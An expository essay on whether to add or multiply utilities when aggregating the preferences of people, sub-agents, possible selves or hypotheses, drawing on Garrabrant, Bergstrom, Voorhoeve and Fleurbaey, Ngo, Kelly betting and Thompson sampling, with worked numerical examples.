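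*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, a forum post, describes Alice and Bob dividing 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for a penny, and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. If they can divide only the tokens, the geometric rule gives them 50 each, which is worth 50 cents to Alice and $500 million to Bob. If Bob can also pay Alice, he takes all the tokens and gives her $500 million, which leaves him no worse off. This is Nash's result for parties who can transfer money freely, and they must have enough money to pay for any change in who gets the tokens.

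A commenter objected that an equal split gives Bob no credit for his better exchange rate. The post's author replied that either of them could block the deal, so the billion dollars depends equally on both. If Bob had paid to acquire his exchange rate, he should recover that cost before they split the rest.

P1 and P2 face the same question. Suppose they can pay each other but can't trade with Q. If all three are separate parties, the geometric rule gives P1 two-thirds of the studio time and has P1 pay P2 1, which leaves each with a utility of 1. P2 gets all the gain from the trade, since the earlier division gave P1 a utility of 1 and P2 a utility of 1/3. The payment of 2/3 splits the gain equally because it is calculated with that division as the zero point.

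Either way, the studio time goes where clustering would send it. If the parties can pay each other, they don't need permission to exploit anyone, because the geometric rule already selects the efficient use. Without payments, P2 is still worse off, even though P1 gained enough to compensate it. Economists call a change a Kaldor-Hicks improvement when the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. A cluster without transfers allows every such change among its members.

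Payments also provide the common unit needed to add preferences. According to the post, Bob's offer to buy a token at a price Alice accepts shows that he values it more than she does, provided that people have enough money to express their preferences. Otherwise, a rich P1 could outbid a poor P2 for the studio without wanting it more.

Desires within one person can't compensate each other with money. The post suggests that parties could transfer weight to each other instead, building on Critch's scheme, in which weight shifts toward better predictors. A desire that gave way now would then have more influence later.

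### Help from the head of the household

In a family, a third person may arrange the compensation. *The Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom 2005) explains the economist Gary Becker's 1974 result that if the head of a household cares about everyone in it and gives money to all of them, even a selfish child will act to maximize the family's total income.

For example, suppose a parent pools the family's income and divides it equally among three people. The daughter could earn 30 more by doing something that costs her brother 60, but the family's income would fall by 30 and her own share by 10, so she doesn't do it. For the same reason, she would give up 30 of her own earnings to let her brother earn 60 more. She can safely earn less to raise the family's total because the parent will share it out.

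The theorem holds only if the head is rich enough to give something to everyone, each member's share grows with the total, and the members care only about what they consume. Bergstrom says the theorem fails in models that make "slight concessions toward realism", and one of his examples is a child who also values leisure.

Suppose a parent divides 100 units of money between a daughter and a son to maximize the sum of the square roots of their utilities. At first, each unit of money gives either child 1 unit of utility, so each gets 50. The daughter then takes more time off. This cuts the family's income to 88 but raises the utility she gets from each unit of money to 1.2, because she has more time to enjoy it. The parent now gives her 48 and her brother 40. Her utility rises from 50 to 57.6, while the children's total utility falls from 100 to 97.6. If the parent maximized the product of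 their utilities instead, each child would get 44, and the daughter's utility would still rise, to 52.8.

In *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, Bergstrom identified the condition that rules this out. In the general case, each child's utility must have the form

uᵢ = A × xᵢ + Bᵢ

where xᵢ is the money spent on child i. Both A and Bᵢ may depend on what everyone in the family does, but A must be the same for every child. The daughter's leisure broke this condition by raising A for her alone.

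Later work relaxes the condition somewhat. *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility* (2015) shows that the theorem can still hold when children can influence how easily the parent can benefit them, provided the parent's preferences have a suitable form. Economists Gugl and Leroux study a related property, that the members of a household all gain or all lose when its opportunities change. They find that a similar condition on utilities is necessary and sufficient for this under a family of rules that includes both the sum and Nash's product.

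Bergstrom also reports that Becker's theorem fails when children can choose between spending now and later, and when a family faces an all-or-nothing choice such as whether to move, like Alice and Bob's choice of city. The theorem supports treating a family as a cluster when the stakes are mostly money and somebody redistributes it, so it applies better to weekly shopping than to a move to Boston.

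### Choices that even out

P2 might agree to lose today's studio time if it will get time in later weeks. Suppose the three parties divide the studio every week, and each week a coin toss decides which of P1 and P2 values the time at 3 and which at 1. If they maximize the product of all three utilities each week, each party gets a third of the time, and P2's utility averages 2/3 a week. If P1 and P2 form a cluster, whichever of them values the time more gets two-thirds of it. P2's utility is then 2 in half the weeks and 0 in the others, for an average of 1.

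After one week, P2 has a 50 percent chance of being worse off than if they had multiplied. The chance falls to 5.5 percent after ten weeks and about 1 in 3,000 after forty. No payments are necessary, and neither party has to care about the other.

The argument fails if P1 always values the time at 3, because P2 then never gets a turn. It is also weak for choices people make once or twice in a lifetime, such as a career or whether to have children, because there may be no later choice large enough to restore the balance.

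The parties can also get these gains without clustering, by applying the geometric rule once to a plan for the whole year. The rule then gives each week's time to whoever values it more, with a third reserved for Q. If P1 had valued the time at 3 every week, the same method would have given each of the three a third, so it protects P2 when the gains don't even out. The advantage of a cluster is that its members don't have to plan a year ahead or keep accounts. Friends who take turns paying for coffee avoid keeping accounts in this way, though they tend to stop taking turns when one of them never pays.

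### A shared fate

If P1's and P2's utilities always rose and fell in proportion, the boundary would make no difference to them, because the sum and the product of their utilities would rank the options identically and neither could gain at the other's expense. Real parties share only some outcomes, and the boundary's effect depends on which ones.

Bergstrom describes a parallel debate in biology. Richard Alexander argued that natural selection favours offspring who maximize their family's reproductive success. Richard Dawkins disputed this using William Hamilton's theory of kin selection, which says that offspring value a sibling's success at half their own. A young animal would then refuse to give up 3 units of food so that a sibling could gain 4, even though the family as a whole would gain. The sibling's 4 units are worth only 2 to the animal giving up the food.

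A model by Carl and Theodore Bergstrom shows when Alexander's conclusion could still hold. One gene controls how an animal behaves when young, and another controls how it behaves as a parent. If reproduction rarely separates the two genes, offspring tend to act in the parent's genetic interest. If it often separates them, some offspring can "blackmail" their parents into giving them more than is best for the family. In this model, parts that can't separate have less to gain from exploiting the whole.

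The parts of a person are bound together even more tightly, since they all die with the same body. A writer who worked through Garrabrant's series in December 2025 considered whether this makes exploitation among the parts acceptable, because no part can fall below a certain level while the person lives. The writer doubted it, because they found by introspection that some parts valued certain things above their own survival.

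This objection seems right. A body can stay healthy for forty years while its owner's desire to paint gets no time at all, so survival protects a desire only if survival is what the desire is for.­

### The line around a person

Philosophers have a more principled reason for treating tradeoffs within one person differently from tradeoffs between people. A visit to the dentist hurts, but the patient gets healthier teeth in return. If someone else got the benefit, the person who bore the pain would not be compensated. David Gauthier, John Rawls, Thomas Nagel and Robert Nozick objected that utilitarianism ignores this difference, known as the separateness of persons.

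*Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons* (Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey, 2012) extends the idea to risks. Albert is ten years old and has seriously impaired vision, which gives him a utility of 0.8. If a stranger does nothing, Albert is equally likely to gain full sight, which would raise his utility to 1, or to lose some of the sight he has, which would lower it by l. The stranger can prevent both outcomes. If Albert's sight gets worse, nothing will compensate him, but the stranger can still tell him that the risk was worth taking for his own sake, because the possible gain and the possible loss were both his.

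Now suppose that Bob has the same impairment, and that doing nothing would either give Bob full sight or make Albert's sight worse, again with even odds. The stranger can tell Albert only that he faced the risk for Bob's sake. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey conclude that some losses are small enough to risk in the first case but not the second.

The geometric rule agrees with them. The table gives the largest loss for which each rule allows the stranger to do nothing. Bob is present in both cases, and everyone's zero point is at a utility of 0.

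| Rule | Albert may gain or lose | Bob may gain, Albert may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic rule | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Geometric rule | 0.2 | 0.178 |
| Expected sum of the logarithms of final utilities | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The geometric rule averages Albert's two futures before multiplying by Bob's utility, so it treats Albert's futures as a cluster and the two boys as separate parties. The size of the difference depends on the zero point. If the zero point were 0.6 for both boys, the limit in the second case would be 0.133.

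The last row is a form of prioritarianism that does not distinguish between the cases. In *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) reject a version of prioritarianism for this reason. An egalitarian who looks only at final outcomes has the same difficulty, because the two cases lead to the same pairs of utilities with the same probabilities. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey argue that an egalitarian must also care about the fairness of people's chances, or hold that inequality affects the strength of each person's claim.

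Others dispute what the cases show. *In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter 2012) replies that prioritarianism is a plausible response to the separateness of persons, even if it disregards the unity of each life. *Prioritarianism* accepts the difference between the cases but attributes it to respect for a person's autonomy. But Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey made Albert a child to set autonomy aside. *Competing Claims and the Separateness of Persons* (2022) argues that the case against prioritarianism rests on intuitions about the worse off, which are unrelated to separateness.

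If the argument works, the boundary belongs around each person. Ann may sacrifice her desire for lunch because she also enjoys the finished report. This reasoning doesn't extend to Alice and Bob when they marry, because they are still two people, however much they share.

Derek Parfit challenged the importance of this line in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that a person's continued existence consists only in physical and psychological connections, such as memories and intentions. These connections vary in strength. A girl of ten who practises the piano for two hours a day may have little in common with the woman of seventy who enjoys playing it.

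Parfit saw that this could affect fairness in two ways. If the woman is in some respects like another person, principles of fair distribution might apply within a single life, and the girl would have a claim of her own. But if the divisions between people are less deep than they seem, those principles might carry less weight everywhere. In Garrabrant's terms, the first idea makes clusters smaller than a person, and the second makes clusters of many people easier to accept.

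One can accept Parfit's account of identity and still keep a boundary around each person for practical reasons. People make plans, own property and keep promises over whole lives, and the girl's parents can expect her to benefit from the lessons at eleven as well as at seventy. These reasons are weaker when the reward for a sacrifice comes many decades later.

### Clusters that are too large or too small

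According to Garrabrant, clusters that are too large allow utility monsters, as when P1 took the whole studio. If clusters are too small, he warns, one could end up "taking actions in proportion to their utilities" and never maximize anything.

Suppose P1, P2 and Q are three jobs, which would pay Ann €300, €100 and €100 for a full week's work. If she treated each job as a party, she would spend a third of her week on each and earn €167. If she added up the pay instead, she would spend the whole week on P1 and earn €300. She should add, because a euro from one job buys as much as a euro from another, and no job is harmed if she neglects it.

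The ratios are the same as in the studio, so we can't decide where to draw the boundary from the utilities alone. We also need to know whether anyone is left with nothing when a utility falls to zero.

That is hard to settle for the parts of a mind. Ann's desires for rest and for company are less interchangeable than her euros, but it isn't clear whether a neglected desire suffers or only Ann does. If only Ann can suffer, "exploiting" her desires is a metaphor, and the reason to give each desire some time is that it would make her happier.

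### Is a common unit enough?

Two commenters on Garrabrant's post independently suggested adding things that can be measured in a common unit and multiplying things that cannot. One also required the members of a cluster to be willing to sacrifice for each other, and thought it plausible that clusters should ideally be as large as possible.

A common unit is necessary. Without a fact that fixes the units, it is arbitrary which member exploits the other, because multiplying P2's utilities by four would make the cluster give its time to P2 instead of P1.

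Comparability isn't enough to justify adding utilities, though. The two patients who need one kidney would benefit equally, so their gains are fully comparable, yet Diamond's argument for tossing a coin still applies. The remote farm's 25-minute wait for a fire engine is also directly comparable with everyone else's wait. The second condition, a willingness to sacrifice, does more to justify adding. A mother who gladly gives her son the last seat in a lifeboat has no complaint against a rule that adds their utilities, but a stranger in her place might.

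Even willingness can mislead if it comes from habit or pressure. A wife who has always put her husband's career first may say that she doesn't mind, and a rule that required only her consent would treat the couple as a cluster. A useful check is whether she could later withdraw that consent without losing her income or home.

Garrabrant thinks the right boundary depends on context. He endorses letting his sub-agents exploit each other in some situations but not in others, and he feels the same about his family, his country and his species. He says he is only offering a way to talk about the problem, which he connects with a hard question about personal autonomy. He suggests we might eventually want a large "circle of exploitation" but should keep it small while we are still learning. That caution makes sense when neglect is hard to reverse. For example, a language that nobody has spoken for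 two generations is difficult to revive if people later discover that they valued it.

### Coalitions and the problem of trust

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, has developed the case for small clusters. In *Coalitional agency*, he proposes thinking of an agent as a coalition of sub-agents that keep their bargains with one another. He is mainly interested in how the goals of advanced AI systems might change, but his examples include the United States, which began as a coalition of states, and people who respect the wishes of their younger selves.

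Such bargains have no outside enforcer. Ngo tentatively answers that someone who breaks their past self's commitments has little reason to expect their future self to keep the ones they make now. He also warns that giving every part a say in every decision can make an organization steadily less functional. One remedy he considers is to give each part its own area of responsibility.

In 2025 Ngo argued that adding utilities is a poor way to merge two agents. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities will give all the cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or be indifferent about who gets it. In the last case, the slightest incentive could lead it to give the whole cake to one of them. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for priority, but the loser would then have a strong reason to back out.

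Commenters replied that the example is too simple. If cakes are sometimes easier to make for Alice and sometimes for Bob, an agent that always helps whoever is easier to help can give both of them more on average. If each extra slice is worth less than the one before, even an agent that maximizes the sum of their utilities will divide the cake. And any merger that is not Pareto-optimal leaves both worse off than they could be.

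Ngo answered that a couple might have to trust one partner to make every decision and take account of the other's utility in order to reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. Few people would hand over that much power, and each partner can also lie about what they want. He therefore favours procedures that work even when neither person trusts the other's word, such as letting one cut the cake and the other choose a piece. The replies show that adding utilities can serve both parties well if their agreement holds, but Ngo's point is that many agreements don't hold.

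*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) studies groups that every member would be glad to join. It represents each agent by the probabilities with which the agent brings about different outcomes, and defines the agent's utility from an outcome as the logarithm of that outcome's probability. A group can combine its members' probabilities by averaging them, or by taking their weighted geometric mean and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Suppose two members with equal weights both strongly favour outcome C but disagree about A and B.

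| Who decides | A | B | C | First member's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member alone | 8% | 2% | 90% | −0.375 |
| Second member alone | 2% | 8% | 90% | −0.458 |
| Arithmetic mean | 5% | 5% | 90% | −0.417 |
| Geometric mean | 4.1% | 4.1% | 91.8% | −0.360 |

The geometric mean shifts probability toward the outcome the two members agree on, so the first member does better in the group than alone, and by symmetry so does the second. Lee and colleagues prove that the arithmetic mean can never benefit some members without harming others, and that the geometric mean can do so only if there are at least three outcomes.

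This is weaker support for multiplying utilities than it appears. Each member's utility is the logarithm of a probability, so multiplying the probabilities amounts to adding the utilities. Lee and colleagues also prove that any agent of this kind can be split into any number of different sub-agents without changing its behaviour. We therefore can't tell from an agent's behaviour which parts it has, or which of them deserve protection.

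### Efficiency and autonomy

In March 2026 Ngo connected Garrabrant's two rules with a wider conflict between economic efficiency and autonomy, which is roughly the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others are hostile. He suspects that adding is closely related to economic thinking, and multiplying to the political thinking that preserves autonomy. He argues that adding makes a group efficient but can leave it internally dysfunctional if taken too far, so multiplying should govern how much adding to allow.

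One of his examples is a tax on the value of land, which economists like because it moves land into productive use. But a community hub on valuable land would owe as much as a business on the same plot, and might have to close. Another example is free trade, which made goods cheaper for Americans but left even most US military supply chains dependent on Chinese production.

Ngo also objects to treating everything as tradable. A leader who would give up their integrity for a good enough offer can't be trusted, and a country that concedes some of its territory makes its promise to defend the rest less believable. This counts against the proposal to add whatever has a common unit, because a group may have good reason to refuse to trade certain things, whatever it is offered.

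Several replies say that economics can handle these cases. If the government shares land tax revenue equally, everyone receives enough to pay the tax on an average plot, which is another form of compensation. A country that wants its own factories can subsidize them directly. Economists have long used repeated games to explain why it is in someone's interest to keep a commitment that requires sacrifice. These replies weaken the claim that economics overlooks autonomy, but each remedy works only while someone continues to bear the burden of maintaining it.

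In the studio example, a payment of 2/3 makes P2 twice as well off in the cluster as it would be with its own third of the studio. But if there is more than a 50 percent chance that P1 will stop paying, P2 does better on average to keep its studio time. Giving up its third may also leave P2 with nothing to fall back on in the next negotiation, which would let P1 offer it less.

Multiplying utilities doesn't guarantee autonomy either. If P1 holds the only key to the studio, P2's third depends on P1's goodwill, just as a payment from P1 would. P2 needs its own key to be safe from P1, and no way of combining their utilities gives it that control.

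## Testing where the boundary lies

Garrabrant leaves the boundary to context, so we can test a proposed boundary only by working out its consequences in particular cases. Three of his examples are detailed enough for this: a person with two conflicting wants, a bet on a coin, and a choice between hypotheses about how the world works.

### Video games and saving the world

Two-thirds of a person wants to save the world, and one-third wants to play video games. The person doesn't yet know how much influence they will have. There are five equally likely worlds, and an hour of work in world i is i times as likely to save the world as an hour in world 1. A plan sets the fraction of time pᵢ to spend working in each world. For the want to save the world, the utility of a plan is proportional to

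S = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅

Garrabrant multiplies S by an astronomical number to reflect the stakes, which makes no difference under the geometric rule. For the want to play games, the utility is the total free time:

L = 5 − (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅)

Working two-thirds of the time in every world gives S = 10 and L = 1.67. The person can satisfy both wants better by working only where it does the most good. The geometric rule picks work times of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, so that S = 12 and L = 2. To check this, we can use the inequality behind the geometric rule. For any other plan, the weighted average of the two ratios is

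(2/3)(S/12) + (1/3)(L/2) = (15 − 2p₁ − p₂ + p₄ + 2p₅)/18

This is never more than 1, because the numerator is at most 18.

The calculation treats the desire to play games as one party, so free time in worlds 1 and 2 makes up for having none in worlds 3, 4 and 5. Garrabrant thinks this misrepresents the desire. He cares about saving the world equally in every possible world, but he wants to play games in the world he is in. He says that before finding out which world that is, the part of him that wants to play would prefer a smaller amount of play spread evenly across the worlds to a larger amount concentrated in a few.

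He therefore replaces the single want for games with five wants, one for each world. Each has a weight of 1/15 and a utility of 1 − pᵢ.

| Plan | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | World 5 | S | Total games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same work everywhere | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 10 | 1.67 |
| One want for games | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| One want for games per world | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 10 | 2.28 |

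The proof of the last row uses only the fact that a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean. The weights are fifteenths, so the rule maximizes the geometric mean of fifteen numbers: ten copies of S and one copy of each 1 − pᵢ. Multiplying each 1 − pᵢ by 10i doesn't affect the choice. The fifteen numbers then add up to 10S + 10(15 − S) = 150 whatever the plan, so their arithmetic mean is 10. Their geometric mean is therefore at most 10, and it reaches 10 only if all fifteen numbers are 10. That requires i(1 − pᵢ) = 1, or pᵢ = 1 − 1/i, and these values do give S = 10.

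The split shows the flaw in the earlier plan, under which the person never played in worlds 3, 4 and 5, and the extra play in worlds 1 and 2 was worth nothing to the desires that lost out. Garrabrant takes a work time of 1 in any world as a sign of exploitation. A work time of 0 is not such a sign, because even though the person does nothing to save world 1, the work done in other worlds serves the desire to save the world.

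Some local wants still get less time than they would if each world made its own bargain. In world 5, the person works 80 percent of the time instead of two-thirds, because the want to save the world uses its whole weight where the leverage is greatest. If every local want were guaranteed a third of the time in its own world, no plan would improve on working two-thirds of the time everywhere, because work could not rise in any world and reducing it would lower S. The result therefore depends on setting the zero point at no games at all, as well as on the boundary. Garrabrant says his plan assumes as much trade between worlds as possible. He accepts that there may be a case for playing more, since the parts of the person that would object are in worlds that don't exist.

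Preferring an even spread is also weak evidence that the want consists of several parties, because someone with a single want for games could have diminishing returns. If their utility were the sum of the square roots of the free time in each world, the geometric rule would leave 36, 16, 9 and 6 percent of the time for games in worlds 2 to 5 without splitting the want. A more informative test is whether enough play in world 1 could make up for none in world 5. If it could, there is one want, but if nothing that happens in world 1 matters to someone in world 5, there are several.

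### A bet between possible selves

Garrabrant divides a person in the same way to explain Kelly betting. Someone with $100 can bet any part of it at even odds on a coin with a 60 percent chance of landing heads. He treats the self who will see heads as one party, with a weight of 0.6, and the self who will see tails as another, with a weight of 0.4. Each self's utility is the money it ends up with, and the zero point is having none. If the person bets b dollars on heads, the geometric rule maximizes

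(100 + b)^0.6 × (100 − b)^0.4

At the maximum, 0.6/(100 + b) = 0.4/(100 − b), so b is $20, which matches Kelly's formula. We can also find this without calculus, because the two selves' final amounts always add up to $200, and the geometric rule divides a fixed total in proportion to the weights, giving them $120 and $80. It is as if one self owned $60 and bet it all on heads while the other owned $40 and bet it all on tails. The two bets partly cancel, leaving $20 on heads.

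Maximizing the sum of the selves' utilities would put the whole $100 on heads, because the heads self's dollars count for 1.5 times as much. In Garrabrant's terms, the heads self would seize the tails self's share for the greater good.

The usual argument for Kelly betting is that, over enough bets, a Kelly bettor almost certainly ends up richer than someone who bets differently under the same conditions. Garrabrant's argument applies even to a single bet, but it puts the boundary in an unusual place. It treats one person's possible futures as separate parties, whereas Nash's solution treats them as a cluster.

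We can't tell from the bets which description is right, since a single party whose utility is the logarithm of wealth would make the same ones. But applying both descriptions at once changes the bet. If utility is the logarithm of wealth plus one dollar, and the possible selves also bargain, the stake falls from $20 to about $17. Garrabrant isn't sure he endorses applying both. He warns that people may have an instinct for Kelly betting and mistake it for a utility that is logarithmic in money.

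The zero point matters again if the bookmaker charges a fee, so that each winning dollar earns only 95 cents. If each self bets its own share, they end up with $117 and $78. Both can do better if the person bets only on heads, because bets that cancel out still incur the fee. With a zero point of no money, the stake is $17.89 and the selves get $117 and $82.11, so the tails self receives the entire saving. A commenter suggested that each self's fallback should be its own share of the money, which makes the zero points $117 and $78. The stake is then $20.36, and both selves gain. But the person would bet only $20 without a fee, and it is hard to see why worse terms should lead to a larger bet.

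### Regrouping the bettors

Garrabrant uses an example with two friends to show why he likes proportional betting. He has $100 and thinks a coin has a 60 percent chance of heads. Kelly also has $100 but thinks the chance is 10 percent. Marge has $200 and no opinion of her own. She thinks Garrabrant and Kelly are equally likely to be right, so she puts the chance of heads at 35 percent. The table compares proportional betting with a majority strategy of betting everything on the more probable side.

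| Bettor | Wealth | Proportional bet | Majority bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant | $100 | $20 on heads | $100 on heads |
| Kelly | $100 | $80 on tails | $100 on tails |
| Garrabrant and Kelly, net | $200 | $60 on tails | Nothing |
| Marge | $200 | $60 on tails | $200 on tails |

Under proportional betting, Marge's bet equals the other two's combined bet. At even odds, someone with wealth W who gives heads a probability p stakes W(2p − 1) on heads, where a negative number means a bet on tails. Adding these stakes across a group gives the same formula, with W as the group's total wealth and p as its average belief, weighted by wealth. So Garrabrant and Kelly's net bet is the same whether they bet separately or pool their money. Under the majority strategy, pooling their money would change their net bet from nothing to $200 on tails. Garrabrant compares this to a voting bloc, in which a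 new member can swing everyone's votes, and suspects that many political disputes are really about where to draw such boundaries.

The match continues after the coin lands heads. Garrabrant now has $120, Kelly $20 and Marge $140. Garrabrant had given heads six times the probability that Kelly did, so Marge now considers him six times as likely to be right. Her probability of heads becomes 37/70, and she stakes $8 on heads. Garrabrant stakes $24 on heads and Kelly $16 on tails, so their net stake is also $8 on heads.

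Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, proved that this holds for whole markets. If every trader is a Kelly bettor who takes prices as given, the market price equals the traders' average belief, weighted by wealth. Each round changes their wealth as Bayes' rule would change the probability that each is right. In a simulation, 100 traders with fixed beliefs bet on an event that happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds. Their wealth ended up distributed almost exactly like the beliefs of a Bayesian who started with no idea of the event's probability.

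Regrouping is harmless only if both sides of a bet are available at the same price. With the 95-cent payout, Garrabrant and Kelly's separate bets come to $61.58 on tails, while Marge stakes only $56.32. The two friends pay the bookmaker for bets they could have made with each other.

Many gamblers stake only half of what Kelly's formula recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that this is the same as a full Kelly bet by someone whose belief is halfway between the gambler's and the market's. Garrabrant describes such a gambler as two agents with half the money each, one who bets on the gambler's judgement and one who defers to the market and doesn't bet. If the first agent keeps winning, it should come to control most of the money. But a half-Kelly gambler divides the money equally again before every round, which protects the second agent's share regardless of the evidence. Garrabrant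 thinks this is reasonable for people who don't fully trust their own reasoning.

Bayesian updating also fits the geometric rule. Suppose a detective gives three suspects probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and then learns that the first has an alibi. If the detective chooses new probabilities q and r for the other two to maximize q^0.3 × r^0.2, they come to 60 and 40 percent, as under Bayes' rule. (Strictly, the first suspect's probability has to approach zero without reaching it, because the full product includes it and would otherwise always be zero.) Maximizing 0.3q + 0.2r would instead make the detective certain of the second suspect's guilt. That result would also depend on how the detective lists the possibilities. If the detective split the second suspect's 30 percent evenly between acting alone and acting with help, maximizing the sum would make the detective certain of the third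 suspect's guilt.

### Groups with fallbacks of their own

Two geometric means combine into one, so the same independence from grouping holds for any set of parties, as long as the groups have no fallbacks. For a group of two with a total weight of W = w₁ + w₂:

(u₁^(w₁/W) × u₂^(w₂/W))^W = u₁^w₁ × u₂^w₂

A writer working through Garrabrant's series in December 2025 noticed that this can fail when groups bargain with each other. If two societies each use the geometric rule among their own members and then negotiate, each measures its gains against a baseline of what it could achieve without the other. Subtracting that baseline from a society's geometric mean generally produces a different outcome from a single negotiation among all the members.

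For example, Ann, Ben and Cora have equal weights and can share one unit of studio time if all three agree. Alone, each would get nothing, so the geometric rule gives them a third each. But Ann and Ben could rent 0.4 units together without Cora and split it equally. If they negotiate as a household, their fallback is 0.2 each, and the rule maximizes

(√(ab) − 0.2)^(2/3) × c^(1/3)

Here a, b and c are the shares of Ann, Ben and Cora. Ann and Ben now get 0.4 each, and Cora gets 0.2. The household's fallback would be zero only if Ann or Ben gained nothing from belonging to it.

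The writer considered this a disappointment for Garrabrant, who had hoped that the same rule would work at every scale. It does limit his claim, but the two calculations differ because the single negotiation leaves out what Ann and Ben can do together. Anyone who prefers its equal split has to explain why Ann and Ben's independence shouldn't leave Cora worse off.

### Three ways to choose between hypotheses

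In *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*, the parties are several hypotheses about how rewards depend on actions. Every day, an agent chooses an action, receives a reward, and updates the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule. For simplicity, the agent considers only the current day's reward. Garrabrant compares three procedures.

- "AIXI" averages each action's expected reward over all the hypotheses and picks the action with the highest average. He borrows the name from Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, which also prescribes the initial probabilities.
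- Plurality finds the best action under each hypothesis, as if each hypothesis cast a vote in proportion to its probability, and picks the action with the most votes.
- Thompson sampling also finds the best action under each hypothesis, but then chooses at random. It sets the odds to maximize the geometric mean, over the hypotheses, of the chance of taking the action that is best under each.

To find those odds, let vₐ be the total probability of the hypotheses under which action a is best, and let pₐ be the chance of taking it. The procedure maximizes the product of the terms pₐ^vₐ, where the chances pₐ must add up to one. This is another division of a fixed amount, so each action's share equals its weight, pₐ = vₐ. The chance of taking an action is therefore the probability that it is best, which is called probability matching. The simplest way to achieve this is to draw one hypothesis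 at random, according to the current probabilities, and take the action that would be best if it were true. *Asymptotic Convergence of Thompson Sampling* (2020) describes the method both as probability matching and as drawing a hypothesis, and treats the two descriptions as equivalent.

Suppose a commuter has three hypotheses about the rewards of three routes.

| Hypothesis | Probability | Route A | Route B | Route C |
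|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 35% | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 20% | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The averages are 4.5 for A, 8 for B and 3.5 for C, so "AIXI" picks B. Plurality picks A, with 45 percent of the votes. Thompson sampling picks A with 45 percent probability, B with 20 percent and C with 35 percent.

"AIXI" puts all the hypotheses into one cluster. Plurality and Thompson sampling keep them separate and average only over the chance events within each one, so their choices depend on what counts as one hypothesis. If we merge hypotheses 2 and 3 into one that leaves the quality of route C to chance, the best route under the merged hypothesis is B, worth 8 against about 6.4 for C. Plurality then switches from A to B, Thompson sampling never takes C, and "AIXI" still picks B.

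Keeping hypotheses separate limits fanaticism, as it did with moral theories. If a hypothesis with a probability of 0.1 percent assigns a million units of reward to some strange action, it dominates the average. Under plurality, the hypothesis has 0.1 percent of the votes, and under Thompson sampling it leads to the strange action one day in a thousand.

Garrabrant remarks that people usually present Thompson sampling without any geometric mean or expected logarithm, but an earlier derivation comes close to his. In *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, Ortega and Braun (2008) looked for an agent that doesn't know which environment is real but behaves as much as possible like an expert on the real one. They measured the difference between the agent and the expert by relative entropy, which is an expected logarithm. If each expert always takes one particular action,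 the difference is minus the logarithm of the agent's chance of taking that action. Minimizing the average difference then amounts to maximizing Garrabrant's geometric mean.

### Exploring just enough to learn

Garrabrant's argument for Thompson sampling is about learning. Suppose a walker can take a road worth 5 or a forest path worth 10, but assigns 90 percent probability to wolves making the path worth 0, when in fact there are no wolves. The path's expected reward is 1, so "AIXI" chooses the road every day, and so does plurality. Walking on the road provides no evidence about wolves, so the walker never learns that there are none.

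A standard remedy is to act at random with a small fixed probability. The walker then learns the truth but keeps taking occasional random actions forever. Reducing the probability over time, say to 1/t on day t, may not be enough. If the supposed wolves appear only on days that are powers of two, the chance of a random action is 1/2 on day 2, 1/4 on day 4, 1/8 on day 8 and so on. The walker has a 29 percent chance of never acting at random on any of those days, and so of never testing the hypothesis.

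Under Thompson sampling, the walker takes the path with a probability of 10 percent on days when the hypotheses disagree about it, so the walker waits ten such days on average to test them. On other days there is nothing to test. After one safe trip on a supposed wolf day, the walker can discard the wolf hypothesis. Garrabrant claims that if the true hypothesis starts with a nonzero probability, the chance of taking the right action approaches 1, while the proportion of days spent exploring falls to zero. He calls this exploring just enough to learn.

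Part of the walker's trouble comes from ignoring the future. Someone who averaged over the hypotheses but planned ahead would lose 4 on the first trip, on average, and gain 0.5 on every later day. With ten days left, the trip would be worth it. But planning ahead doesn't always help. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, note that a Bayesian planner may never explore enough to overcome the bias in its initial probabilities.

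Leike and colleagues proved a version of Garrabrant's claim for agents that do plan ahead. Their agent draws a hypothesis, follows the best plan under it for a while, and then draws again. If the truth is among the hypotheses, the expected gap between the agent's prospects and the best possible ones shrinks to zero. But the agent may never stop making mistakes. In one example, there are infinitely many hypotheses about which future day a shortcut might open. The agent keeps checking, more and more rarely but infinitely often, and loses a little each time.

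Other results show how much reward is lost to this exploration. A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options with unknown average rewards. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) shows that the total loss from Thompson sampling in simple win-or-lose bandits grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. It also proves that in some two-player games, the loss grows at least this fast for any method that works well in every case. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that players who all use Thompson sampling in a game they don't know reach an equilibrium.

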